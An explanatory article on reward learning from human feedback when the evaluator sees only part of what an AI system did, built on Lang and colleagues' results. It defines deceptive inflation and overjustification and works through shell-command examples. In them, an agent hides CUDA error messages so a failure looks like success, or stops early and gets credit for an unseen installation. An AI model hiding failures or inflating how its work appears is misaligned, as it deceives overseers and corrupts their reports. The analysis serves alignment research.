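# Robustness guarantees for reward learning from partially observed human feedback

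## What does it mean to learn a reward from someone who sees only part of what happened?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. A person compares two examples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to infer a reward function, a rule that scores situations with numbers. The developer then trains the system to earn as much reward as possible. Companies use RLHF and its variants on large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The method is appealing because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a formula for a good answer.

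Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that the person giving feedback sees everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that this is often false. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up has not seen the web pages that the model read while writing the answer. A coding assistant does much of its work in the background. As tasks get longer, people also run out of time to check everything a system did, even when they have access to it. A robustness guarantee in this setting is a theorem that, under stated conditions, the reward learned from such a person is close enough to the true one that a system trained on it still behaves well.

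The person who judges is the evaluator. The algorithm that infers a reward from the judgements is the learner.

### States, trajectories and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of finitely many states. At each step the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The system chooses its actions according to a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory ξ = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T) is the sequence of states in one complete run. Only sequences that some policy could produce count as trajectories.

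The reward R(s) scores a single state. The return G(ξ) scores a whole run by adding up the rewards along it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(ξ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γ^T R(s_T)

Since both the policy and the world may involve chance, one policy can produce many trajectories. Its expected return J(π) is the average of G over these trajectories, weighted by how likely each is under π. Training aims to find a policy with the highest J.

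The return map Γ converts rewards to returns. It is a matrix with a row for each trajectory and a column for each state, and each entry is the discounted count of that trajectory's visits to that state, so G = ΓR. The set of returns that some reward can produce is the image of this map, im Γ, which can be much smaller than the set of all ways of assigning numbers to trajectories. Suppose a trajectory starts in state x₁ or x₂ and ends in y₁ or y₂, and all four combinations are possible. Then G(x₁y₁) + G(x₂y₂) must equal G(x₁y₂) + G(x₂y₁) for any reward, because both sides add up the same four terms. Constraints like this one help a learner with poor data by ruling out returns that the data alone would allow.

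### The baseline: an evaluator who sees everything

In the simplest form of RLHF the evaluator sees two trajectories and picks one. People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard model makes the choice random. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability of preferring ξ to ξ′ is

P(ξ ≻ ξ′) = σ(β(G(ξ) − G(ξ′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β > 0 sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better run. With β = 1, the evaluator picks a run whose return is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and one whose return is higher by 3 about 95% of the time. If two runs are equally good, the evaluator picks each one 50% of the time.

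How much can a learner recover from such choices, given as many of them as it likes? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answered this for the fully observed case, and Lang and colleagues restate the answer as their starting point: the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant. The argument is short. Unlimited data reveal each probability exactly, and the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so the learner can invert it:

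G(ξ) − G(ξ′) = (1/β) · log( P(ξ ≻ ξ′) / P(ξ′ ≻ ξ) )

Fix one trajectory as a reference point, and this formula gives the return of every other trajectory relative to it. Only the return of the reference run itself stays unknown. That missing constant does no harm, because adding c to the return of every trajectory adds c to the expected return of every policy and leaves their ranking as it was. So the comparisons fix the best policy. (A learner that does not know β recovers returns only up to a positive scale factor as well, which also leaves the ranking alone.)

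This result depends heavily on the form of the evaluator's mistakes, because the learner infers how far apart two returns are from how often the evaluator errs. An evaluator who never erred would reveal only the order of the runs, and Skalse and colleagues show that such noiseless comparisons carry strictly less information than Boltzmann ones. The missing information matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 10. An even gamble between the worst and best runs is worth 5 on average, which is better than getting the middle run for certain. If the middle return were 9 instead, the order would be the same, but the certain run would be better than the gamble. A learner that has only the order therefore cannot determine which option is better. Real people's errors do not follow the Boltzmann formula either. Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality an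 optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those that appear under it.

### Why the reward itself may stay unknown

Knowing the return of every run is not enough to determine the reward. Lang and colleagues give an example with two states, in which every run starts in a, moves to b and ends. Adding 1 to the reward of a and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of b changes the return by 1 − γ · (1/γ) = 0. Comparing complete runs therefore cannot reveal the change, and no policy gains or loses from it.

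The general version of this trick is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ on states and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, and over an unending run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every possible starting state, every return shifts by the same constant. For unending runs and rewards that attach to moves between states, Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann comparisons of complete runs determine the reward except for this kind of shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward of impossible moves. All rewards that fit the data therefore have the same best policies. Their general principle is that ambiguity is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

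The qualifier "in the intended use" matters because the invisible change in the two-state example becomes a real change in what the system pursues if the developer later puts it into a world where state a need not lead to b. The same problem arises when moves that were impossible during training become possible afterwards, since the comparisons gave no information about their reward. For a fixed environment, though, the return is the right target, and the guarantees for evaluators with partial sight mostly concern the return.

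### An evaluator with a partial view

Under partial observation, the evaluator sees observations instead of states. Each state s produces an observation o with probability P_O(o | s), and these probabilities form the observation kernel. The kernel may be deterministic, as when a program writes a fixed line to a log file, and several states may produce the same observation. The evaluator therefore sees a trajectory ξ as a sequence of observations, ω.

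From ω the evaluator forms a belief about what really happened: a probability B(ξ | ω) for each trajectory. Lang and colleagues collect these probabilities in the belief matrix B, with one row per observation sequence and one column per trajectory. Each row must sum to 1, and the model asks nothing else of it. A perfectly rational evaluator would fill in the rows by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior over the policies that the system might be following, but a gullible or paranoid evaluator has a belief matrix too. Multiplying the matrix by the return function gives the expected return in the evaluator's eyes, (B·G)(ω), and this quantity now drives the choices:

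P(ω ≻ ω′) = σ(β((B·G)(ω) − (B·G)(ω′)))

Full observation is the special case in which the evaluator sees ξ and believes that ξ is what happened, so B is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

An example from Lang and colleagues illustrates the new formula. An AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add shell syntax that suppresses error messages. In each of three possible runs, the agent installs the drivers successfully. In the first, it then stops. In the second, it tries to install CUDA with error messages suppressed, and fails. In the third, it tries with normal logging, and fails. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the score, a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further penalty, set here to 1. An evaluator who sees a log that mentions only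 the drivers considers the first two runs equally likely.

| Run | Log | True return | Return in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, then stop | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| Drivers, then hidden CUDA failure | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| Drivers, then logged CUDA failure | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |

The first two runs differ by 6 in true return, but the evaluator sees the same log for both and so judges them the same in every comparison. The evaluator values each run at the average of the two returns, ½ · 1 + ½ · (−5) = −2. With β = 1, this evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the logged one about 88% of the time, whereas an evaluator who saw everything would prefer it about 27% of the time.

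This apparent return of a trajectory ξ is its observed return, G_obs(ξ). If the kernel is deterministic, G_obs(ξ) is (B·G)(ω) for the one sequence ω that ξ produces. If the kernel is random, it is the average of (B·G)(ω) over the sequences that ξ might produce. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds the true return, which is 3 for the hidden failure, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls below the true return, which is 3 for the agent that stopped.

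Inverting the sigmoid now recovers B·G up to a constant, rather than G itself. A learner that mistakes this observed return for the true one may reward concealment. A learner that knows B can try to undo the averaging, but the evaluator's choices may not determine G. In the example, if we swap the true returns of the first two runs, so that hiding a failure is worth 1 and stopping is worth −5, the average is still −2 and the evaluator's choices among the three runs have the same probabilities as before. Whether such a swap can go undetected in the data from a whole environment depends on whether some reward on states could produce it, which im Γ determines.

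### Whose view is partial?

In the model of Lang and colleagues, only the evaluator lacks information about what happened. The policy acts on the full state, and the learner has the complete trajectories. In the simplest version, the learner also has the evaluator's observations, which is realistic if the software that produces the log can send the learner a copy. Otherwise, the learner has only the probabilities of the possible observations and must use choice frequencies averaged over them.

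The learner can also lack information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that never sees the state. They are motivated by the case of a language model in conversation, which receives text and clicks, while the state includes the user's goals, beliefs and mood. Two conversations can end in the same message and still call for different replies, because what came before suggests that the users differ in these ways. A reward defined on the latest message alone would score a given reply the same in both. The learner therefore keeps a belief b_t, which gives the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each new observation. This is called filtering. The reward of an action a under a belief b is the average Σ b(s) r(s, a) over the hidden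 states s, where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

Both settings involve beliefs over things unseen, and the mathematics looks similar, but the errors have different sources. The belief matrix B describes a person. It may be biased in any direction, and more data about the environment will not reveal the bias. The filter's belief b_t is the learner's own calculation, which is correct if the learner has the right model of how states change and produce observations. In practice the learner estimates this model, so each update adds a little error, and the errors can build up over a long run. But the learner can improve the model by collecting more trajectories.

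Zolnouri and Cayci also distinguish their problem from one studied by Kausik and colleagues (2024), in which the environment is visible but the evaluator has a hidden internal state that affects the feedback. Lang and colleagues model the evaluator's beliefs but assume that no other changing internal state affects the feedback.

### When is a learned return good enough?

Ĝ is the return the learner infers, Ĵ(π) is the expected return of a policy π under Ĝ, π̂ is the policy that maximises Ĵ, and π⋆ is the truly best policy. Results in this field give one of three kinds of guarantee about these quantities.

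The strictest standard is exact recovery, which requires Ĝ = G + c on every possible trajectory for some constant c. Full observation achieves this with unlimited data, and π̂ is then exactly as good as π⋆.

A weaker standard requires only that, once the constant is removed, Ĝ(ξ) lies within a stated error ε of G(ξ) for every trajectory. The expected return of any policy is an average over trajectories, and an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so Ĵ(π) then lies within ε of J(π) for every policy. Lang and colleagues measure the error by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all trajectories. This is never smaller than the largest single error and can be far larger. For example, an error of 0.1 on each of 10,000 trajectories has a Euclidean length of 10, but the resulting error in any policy's expected return is at most 0.1.

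The third standard concerns the learned policy rather than the learned return. It bounds the policy's regret, J(π⋆) − J(π̂), which is the true expected return lost by optimising the wrong function. This is the quantity that matters to a developer. The standard is also the easiest of the three to satisfy, because a learned return can be badly wrong without affecting the choice of policy, as when every return is doubled.

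An error bound on expected returns leads to a regret bound by a short argument. Suppose Ĵ(π) is within ε of J(π) for every policy π. Then

J(π⋆) ≤ Ĵ(π⋆) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε

Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε

and so the regret is at most 2ε. The first and last inequalities use the error bound, once for each policy, and the middle one holds because π̂ maximises Ĵ. An unknown additive constant in Ĵ would cancel. If the training procedure finds only a policy within η of the maximum of Ĵ, the same steps give 2ε + η.

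The factor of 2 is the best possible in general. If two policies have true values 1 and 0, and the learner underrates the good one by ½ and overrates the bad one by ½, they tie. The learner may then pick the bad one, for a regret of 1, which is 2ε. In particular cases, though, the bound can be very loose. In the software agent example, if CUDA installs successfully half the time (a success is worth 10) and the learner takes the observed returns at face value, its largest error on any policy is 3, so the bound limits regret to at most 6. The learner's actual regret is 0.5, because it prefers installing with errors suppressed, truly worth 3, to installing with normal logging, truly worth 3.5. The bound holds but is close to useless here, since it does not even rule out stopping after the drivers, which is worth 1.

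The proof uses the error bound for only two policies, and in only one direction for each. The learner must not underrate π⋆ by much or overrate π̂ by much. Accuracy on typical behaviour is not enough to ensure this, because π̂ is not determined until learning has finished, and optimisation picks it because Ĵ rates it highly, which favours policies that Ĵ overrates. A learned return with a small average error on the training data can therefore still have a large error on π̂. Requiring the bound to hold for every policy avoids this problem, but it is stricter than necessary because it also demands accuracy on behaviour that no sensible policy would show.

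## How much is lost if the learner ignores the partial observation?

Standard RLHF does not model the evaluator's beliefs. The learner fits a return function to the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen every run in full, and the developer then trains a policy on that function. The loss from ignoring partial observation depends on how much the evaluator's misjudgement of the truly best policy differs from their misjudgement of the policy that training selects.

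### What standard training learns

Suppose observations are deterministic. The evaluator's choices between trajectories then follow the Boltzmann formula with the observed return G_obs in place of G. A learner that assumes full observation inverts the sigmoid as before, so with unlimited data it infers G_obs plus a constant. Lang and colleagues conclude in Proposition 4.1 that the learned policy π̂ maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the trajectories that π produces.

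J_obs is also the average true return of the trajectories the evaluator believes happened. A policy can raise it by producing trajectories with higher return, or by producing observations that lead the evaluator to believe such trajectories happened.

The argument requires that observations be deterministic and that the learner be free to assign any return to any run. If observations are random, the choice frequencies for a pair of runs are averages of many sigmoid values, and inverting such an average does not give the average difference in return. The learner needs the freedom to assign any return because G_obs need not lie in im Γ, so a learner that scores single states and adds up the scores may be unable to represent it.

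The same problem can arise even when the evaluator sees everything. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider an evaluator who judges by features, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. This evaluator may see the whole proof and still misjudge it, and standard RLHF again learns the return as it appears to the evaluator. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to evaluators who are unsure what will happen next.

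### From misjudged runs to lost return

In symbols, a trajectory's overestimation error is E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ)) and its underestimation error is E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ)). At least one of them is always zero, so their difference E⁺(ξ) − E⁻(ξ) is G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ). Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of the two errors over the runs of a policy π. Averaging both sides gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

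Solving this for J(π), once for the truly best policy π⋆ and once for π̂, and subtracting, we get an exact formula for the regret:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [Ē⁺(π̂) − Ē⁺(π⋆)] + [Ē⁻(π⋆) − Ē⁻(π̂)] − [J_obs(π̂) − J_obs(π⋆)]

The last bracket cannot be negative, because π̂ maximises J_obs. Dropping it leaves an upper bound:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ [Ē⁺(π̂) − Ē⁺(π⋆)] + [Ē⁻(π⋆) − Ē⁻(π̂)]

The learned policy's regret is at most its increase in average overestimation plus its decrease in average underestimation, both relative to the best policy.

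In the software agent example with a 50% chance that CUDA installs, the learner chose to suppress error messages and lost 0.5. Half of the runs under that policy are hidden failures, which the evaluator overrates by 3, so the average overestimation is 1.5. With normal logging, both errors are zero. The new bound is therefore 1.5, while the general argument based on the largest error gives 6. The new bound exceeds the actual loss by 1, which equals the dropped bracket, since suppressing errors appears to be worth 4.5 and normal logging 3.5.

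### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name a failure after each of the two brackets in the bound. Both definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

- π shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates π more, and π looks better.
- π shows overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates π less, but π is truly worse.

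Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also take a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents see the work in progress. This is overjustification, because the detour makes the cleaning take longer and disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television.

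Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues covers every case in which ignoring partial observation does harm. If observations are deterministic, π⋆ is truly best but does not maximise J_obs, and π̂ maximises J_obs but is not truly best, then π̂ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π⋆.

The proof follows in a few lines from the regret bound. Since π̂ is not truly optimal, its regret is positive, so at least one of the two brackets is positive. If overestimation rises, π̂ meets the first condition for deceptive inflation, and it meets the second because π⋆ does not maximise J_obs. If underestimation falls, π̂ meets the first condition for overjustification, and it meets the second because its true expected return is lower than π⋆'s.

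Neither definition refers to intentions. Trial and error can produce a policy that misleads people without any representation of what they believe. The choice of the best policy, π⋆, as the reference also matters. Emmons told Filan that the team had considered other comparisons and found that they could greatly change the definition's meaning. For example, a system that does nothing leaves its user ignorant of the names on page 79 of the phone book, but few people would call it deceptive just because another system could have read them out. Using π⋆ has an odd consequence too. If π⋆ happens to keep people very well informed, a learned policy that merely informs them less can count as deceptive.

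### When is it safe to ignore partial observation?

The bound gives a first condition for robustness, which is that neither average error shifts much between π⋆ and π̂. The regret is then small, however large the errors are. For example, if an evaluator overrates every run by 100, the learner still finds the best policy.

Large regret can therefore occur without a large error in the evaluator's rating of the chosen option, and vice versa. Lang and colleagues give an example of the former with four outcomes, a, b, c and d, worth 10, −20, 4 and 2. The evaluator cannot tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the members of each pair equally likely, so a and b each appear to be worth −5, and c and d each appear to be worth 3. If aiming for d occasionally leads to b, the learner chooses c over d. The evaluator underrates c by only 1, but the regret is 6 because the learner avoided the best option,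 a, which the evaluator underrated by 15.

Now suppose the values are 10, 8, 2 and 0, and aiming for a leads to d half the time. The best choice is then b, which appears to be worth 9, so the learner chooses it. The evaluator overrates this policy by 1, but the regret is zero.

The condition is hard to check by measurement, because computing the two errors requires the true returns, and a developer who had those could compute J directly. It is more useful as an assumption that developers can argue for from what they know about the setting. For instance, it holds if the evaluator misjudges only events that the system can neither influence nor make more or less visible.

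Both parts of that requirement matter, because a policy may respond to luck it cannot control. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a run can start in either of two states, a and b, which the evaluator cannot tell apart. From a, the system can go to the final state directly or through b, while from b it always goes directly. Suppose a gives a reward of −10, b gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. After a start in a, the best policy goes through b and collects 0.9. But this extra step reveals that the run began in a, while the direct route looks the same as a start in b. If the evaluator considers both starts equally likely after seeing the direct route, that route appears to be worth −4.5 and the detour −9.1. The learned policy therefore goes directly, which hides the bad start but loses 0.9. If the signs of both rewards are reversed, it takes the detour, which reveals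 the good start but again loses 0.9.

### An agent that hides error messages

In the CUDA example, let p be the probability that the installation succeeds and r the extra penalty for hiding a failure. Let p_hide be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a log that mentions only the drivers. A successful installation adds 10 and appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. Policies that skip the drivers are worse on both measures than their counterparts, so three policies matter.

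| After installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 15p − 4 | 15p − 4 |
| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | 15p − 4 − (1 − p)r | 11p + (1 − p)(1 − p_hide(5 + r)) |

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure appears to be worth −4, and a hidden one appears to be worth 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better when

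p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent hides errors unless the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 1/2, because an evaluator who minds concealment more also gives an ambiguous log a lower rating.

If p is above 1/3, the best policy is to install with normal logging. An evaluator below the threshold causes deceptive inflation, with a regret of (1 − p)r, while one above it causes no loss, even though the learner still ignores the partial observation.

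If p is below 1/3, the installation is not worth attempting, and the best policy is to stop after the drivers. No value of p_hide leads the learner to this policy, as long as success is possible. Suppressing errors produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping. The learner therefore hides failures or, if p_hide is above the threshold, installs with normal logging.

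When p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.9, the learner chooses normal logging, worth −2.5, over stopping, worth 1. The evaluator underrates stopping by 5.4 because stopping looks so much like a hidden failure, so the bound on regret is 5.4, while the actual regret is 3.5. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, and the open log shows that it hid nothing. Emmons agreed with Filan that such overjustification penalizes caution. At p_hide = 0.5, the learned policy suppresses errors and meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification, with a regret of 4.4.

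### An agent that logs too much

In the second example, the agent installs Python, which is worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. Success with NumPy adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. The default log records only errors, so it looks the same whether NumPy installs successfully or the agent stops after Python. A verbose option also records success, but the evaluator dislikes the long output, which reduces the reward by r. Let p be the probability that the installation succeeds, and p_default the probability that the evaluator assigns to a silent success when the log shows only Python.

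| After installing Python | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 + 5p_default |
| Install NumPy with default logging | 6p | p(1 + 5p_default) |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | p(6 − r) | p(6 − r) |

If p is above 1/6, default logging is truly best. The learner never chooses it unless success is certain. Whatever the evaluator believes, default logging looks like stopping when it succeeds and produces a visible error when it fails, so stopping looks better. The learner's real choice is between stopping and verbose logging, and it stops when

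p_default > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, this threshold is 0.3. An evaluator who gives silent success a probability of 0.1 gets verbose logging, which has a true value of 2.5, compared with 3 for the best policy. This is overjustification, with a regret of 0.5. An evaluator who gives it a probability of 0.9 gets an agent that stops after Python and receives credit for NumPy, with a larger regret of 2. The regret jumps as the belief crosses the threshold, although the apparent values change smoothly. A learner that uses the evaluator's true beliefs avoids the loss in both cases.

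Changing how the evaluator answers would not always help either. Lang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. Suppose they are worth 0, 1 and 10, the evaluator cannot tell the last two apart, and aiming for the 10 leads to the 0 one time in ten. Aiming for the 10 is best, with a value of 9. But the learner must give the 1 and the 10 the same score, however the evaluator chooses. If that score is higher than the 0's score, the learned policy aims for the 1, because it can reach the 1 every time. If it is lower, the policy aims for the 0.

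### Do simulations match the thresholds?

Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds with a simulated evaluator. They set p = 0.5 and varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief. The learner received the exact choice probability for every pair of distinct runs (28 pairs in the CUDA example). It then fitted one reward per state by logistic regression. Lang and colleagues used value iteration, a standard algorithm, to find the agent's best policy under the fitted rewards.

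In the CUDA example, behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction except in four settings, where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop.

A likely reason for the four mismatches is that the learner could score only single states. In the NumPy example, any reward on states must satisfy

G(Python, then stop) + G(NumPy fails at once) = G(stop at once) + G(Python, then NumPy fails)

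because both sides add up the same rewards. The observed returns break this rule. The left side is (1 + 5p_default) − 1 = 5p_default and the right side is 0. The learner must therefore compromise, and a compromise tends to score stopping too low, which favours verbose logging. In the CUDA example the observed returns satisfy the corresponding equation, because Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that mentions only the drivers. A reward on states can then reproduce G_obs exactly.

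These simulations test the algebra and the training procedure, but not the model of the evaluator, because the researchers programmed the simulated evaluator to follow that model. However, Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The loss disappears in one special case, when the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the runs, how the environment behaves and how it produces observations, and updates by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) then equals J(π). The evaluator's estimate for each log is the true average return over the runs of π that lead to it, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the regret formula, Ē⁺ equals Ē⁻ for each policy and the bound is zero.

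In the CUDA example, suppose a log mentions only the drivers. An evaluator who knows that the agent always suppresses errors will take the log as proof of a failure, while one who knows that the agent always stops will consider it harmless. Each assigns the right value to the agent's policy. Someone who saw no log could do the same by calculating the expected return from the policy itself.

The assumptions are unrealistic because people give feedback while training is still changing the policy, and without a full specification of the policy or the environment. The special case also requires a different belief for each policy, whereas the matrix B gives one belief for each log. Good reasoning from a sensible prior is not enough. Emmons told Filan that if a robot works in a room without a camera, even a person with well-calibrated expectations about robots cannot give useful feedback on what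 this one did there.

Filan also raised a circularity, which is that the evaluator's belief changes the policy it is supposed to describe. Suppose p is above 1/3 and the evaluator starts with p_hide = 0.5 and r = 1. Training produces an agent that always suppresses errors, so the correct p_hide for that agent is 1. If the evaluator adopts that value, retraining produces an agent that logs normally.

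### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular variant of RLHF that trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without first fitting a reward model. It does not avoid the problem. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, describe a more general algorithm that reduces to DPO when each run consists of a single choice. Their algorithm learns a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For a fixed policy, Q determines the reward:

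r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected value of the next state)

The algorithm can therefore adjust Q until the implied rewards fit the evaluator's preferences. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under conditions that make the solution unique, the algorithm converges to the best policy for the reward that minimises the misfit to the preferences plus a regularisation term that discourages extreme rewards. Lang and colleagues point out that if the preferences come from partial observations, the implied return is G_obs, and deceptive inflation and overjustification follow as before. Because of the regularisation, the implied return only approximates G_obs. If the resulting policy falls short of the maximum of J_obs by η, the regret bound increases by η.

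Emmons expects the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good people believe the outcome to be. The derivation of the bound supports this, because it requires only that π̂ look at least as good as π⋆. For example, the same bound applies when a manager compares several finished systems and picks the one that looks best, with π⋆ as the one that is actually best.

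## If the evaluator's beliefs are known exactly, when does feedback determine the return?

Suppose the learner accounts for the evaluator's partial observation. It knows the evaluator's exact belief matrix B and which observations the evaluator saw, and it has unlimited comparisons. It can then invert the sigmoid to obtain B·G, the evaluator's expected return for each observation sequence, up to an additive constant. It must still infer G from these expected returns, and more than one return function may produce the same ones.

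Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if it gives every choice the same probability as the true return function does. No number of comparisons can distinguish between feedback-compatible return functions, so feedback determines the return only if they are all equal up to a constant.

### Which returns fit the same feedback?

The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the return that B maps to zero. Such a change may raise the return of some runs and lower that of others, but the evaluator's average return for each observation sequence stays the same. In the CUDA example, if the evaluator considers stopping and a hidden failure equally likely, swapping their returns is one such change.

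Many such changes are impossible, though, because the true return is a sum of rewards on states. A learner that uses this fact can discard every candidate outside im Γ, the set of returns that some reward can produce. The remaining changes, which some reward could produce and which would leave all feedback the same, form the set ker B ∩ im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity.

By their Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ in im Γ is feedback-compatible if and only if

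G̃ = G + G′ + c

for some G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ and some constant c. The choices therefore determine the return up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero. The theorem assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β. The observations may be random, and the beliefs may be irrational, as long as each row of B sums to 1.

Every such G̃ fits the feedback. Applying B to both sides gives B·G̃ = B·G + c, because B·G′ is zero and B, which takes averages, leaves the constant c unchanged. The constant cancels whenever the evaluator compares two observation sequences, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

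For the other direction, suppose G̃ gives the same choice probabilities as G. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so the differences in rating must match as well:

(B·G̃)(ω) − (B·G̃)(ω′) = (B·G)(ω) − (B·G)(ω′) for all ω and ω′

Hence B·G̃ exceeds B·G by the same number c on every observation sequence. Let G′ = G̃ − G − c. Then B·G′ = 0, so G′ lies in ker B. It also lies in im Γ, because each of its three terms is the return for some reward. For the constant c, that reward is c(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^(T+1)) in every state, or c/(T + 1) if γ = 1.

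More precise feedback would not reduce the ambiguity. The Boltzmann model matters here only because it lets the learner recover B·G from choices. If the evaluator instead reported the exact value of (B·G)(ω) for every log, the learner would gain only the missing constant, since G and G + G′ have the same B·G. The information is lost before the evaluator gives feedback, when they average over the runs that could have produced a log.

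### How does this differ from reward shaping?

Potential shaping also leaves all feedback unchanged, but under the usual assumptions it shifts every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding an element of the ambiguity to the return can raise the return of one run and lower that of another, which can change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues therefore regard the ambiguity as missing information about what the evaluator wants.

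A nonzero ambiguity can still be harmless. Replacing G with G + G′ changes the value of a policy π by the average of G′ over the runs of π. If this average is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies doesn't change. Suppose each run ends with a hidden coin toss, which the evaluator knows to be fair. The learner cannot find out how much the evaluator cares about heads, but this doesn't affect the ranking because no policy can affect the coin. Ambiguity can do harm when a policy can choose between runs that look alike, as when an agent decides whether to suppress error messages.

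### When is the ambiguity zero?

In Corollary C.4, Lang and colleagues relate the theorem to two conditions that are easier to state:

- ker B = {0}. Every change to the return alters the evaluator's rating of some observation sequence. Such a matrix B is injective.
- ker(B·Γ) = {0}. Every change to the reward alters some rating.

Either condition makes the ambiguity zero. If ker B is zero, the ambiguity is zero because it is contained in ker B. If ker(B·Γ) is zero, any G′ in the ambiguity equals Γ·R′ for some reward R′. Then B·Γ·R′ = B·G′ = 0, so R′ is zero and G′ is too. This second condition also lets the learner recover the reward itself, up to a constant.

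Neither condition implies the other. An evaluator who sees everything has an injective B, but in the two-state environment where every run goes from a to b, shaping can still change the reward without changing any rating.

The opposite case occurs in the example with two starting states, a and b, that the evaluator cannot tell apart. The direct routes from a and from b look the same, so B is not injective. Even so, the learner can recover both rewards. In the full version of the example a run can also start in the final state, and the return of that run can serve as zero. The evaluator rates the direct route at −4.5 and the detour from a through b at −9.1. If x and y are the rewards of a and b, the learner knows that

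½x + ½y = −4.5 and x + 0.9y = −9.1

The only solution is x = −10 and y = 1, which is correct. Discounting makes the solution unique. With γ = 1, the second equation would be twice the first, and the learner could find only the sum of the two rewards.

Neither condition is necessary, as the NumPy example will show. The return can be recovered if and only if the ambiguity is zero. The "if" direction follows directly from the theorem. For the converse, suppose the choices determine the return up to a constant, and let G′ be in the ambiguity. Then G + G′ fits the feedback, so G′ must be a constant. But B maps every constant to itself and maps G′ to zero, so G′ = 0.

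The evaluator gives one rating per observation sequence. If the dimension of im Γ is greater than the number of observation sequences, at least two return functions in im Γ must produce the same ratings, whatever the evaluator believes, so the feedback can't determine the return.

### The ambiguity in the two shell-command examples

The CUDA example fails this test because the returns in im Γ can vary in six independent ways, but its eight possible runs produce only five possible logs.

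Lang and colleagues find a change to the returns of successful installations that the feedback cannot detect. A success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two returns from the evaluator's choices. The true return is 11 in both cases, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, the learner may infer 12 for success with errors suppressed and 10 for success with normal logging. A reward function can assign these different returns because the two kinds of success are different states. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the inferred value is ½ · 12 + ½ · (−5) = 3.5 for suppressing errors and ½ · 10 + ½ · (−4) = 3 for normal logging. The learned policy therefore hides failures, even though the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and fits the feedback perfectly.

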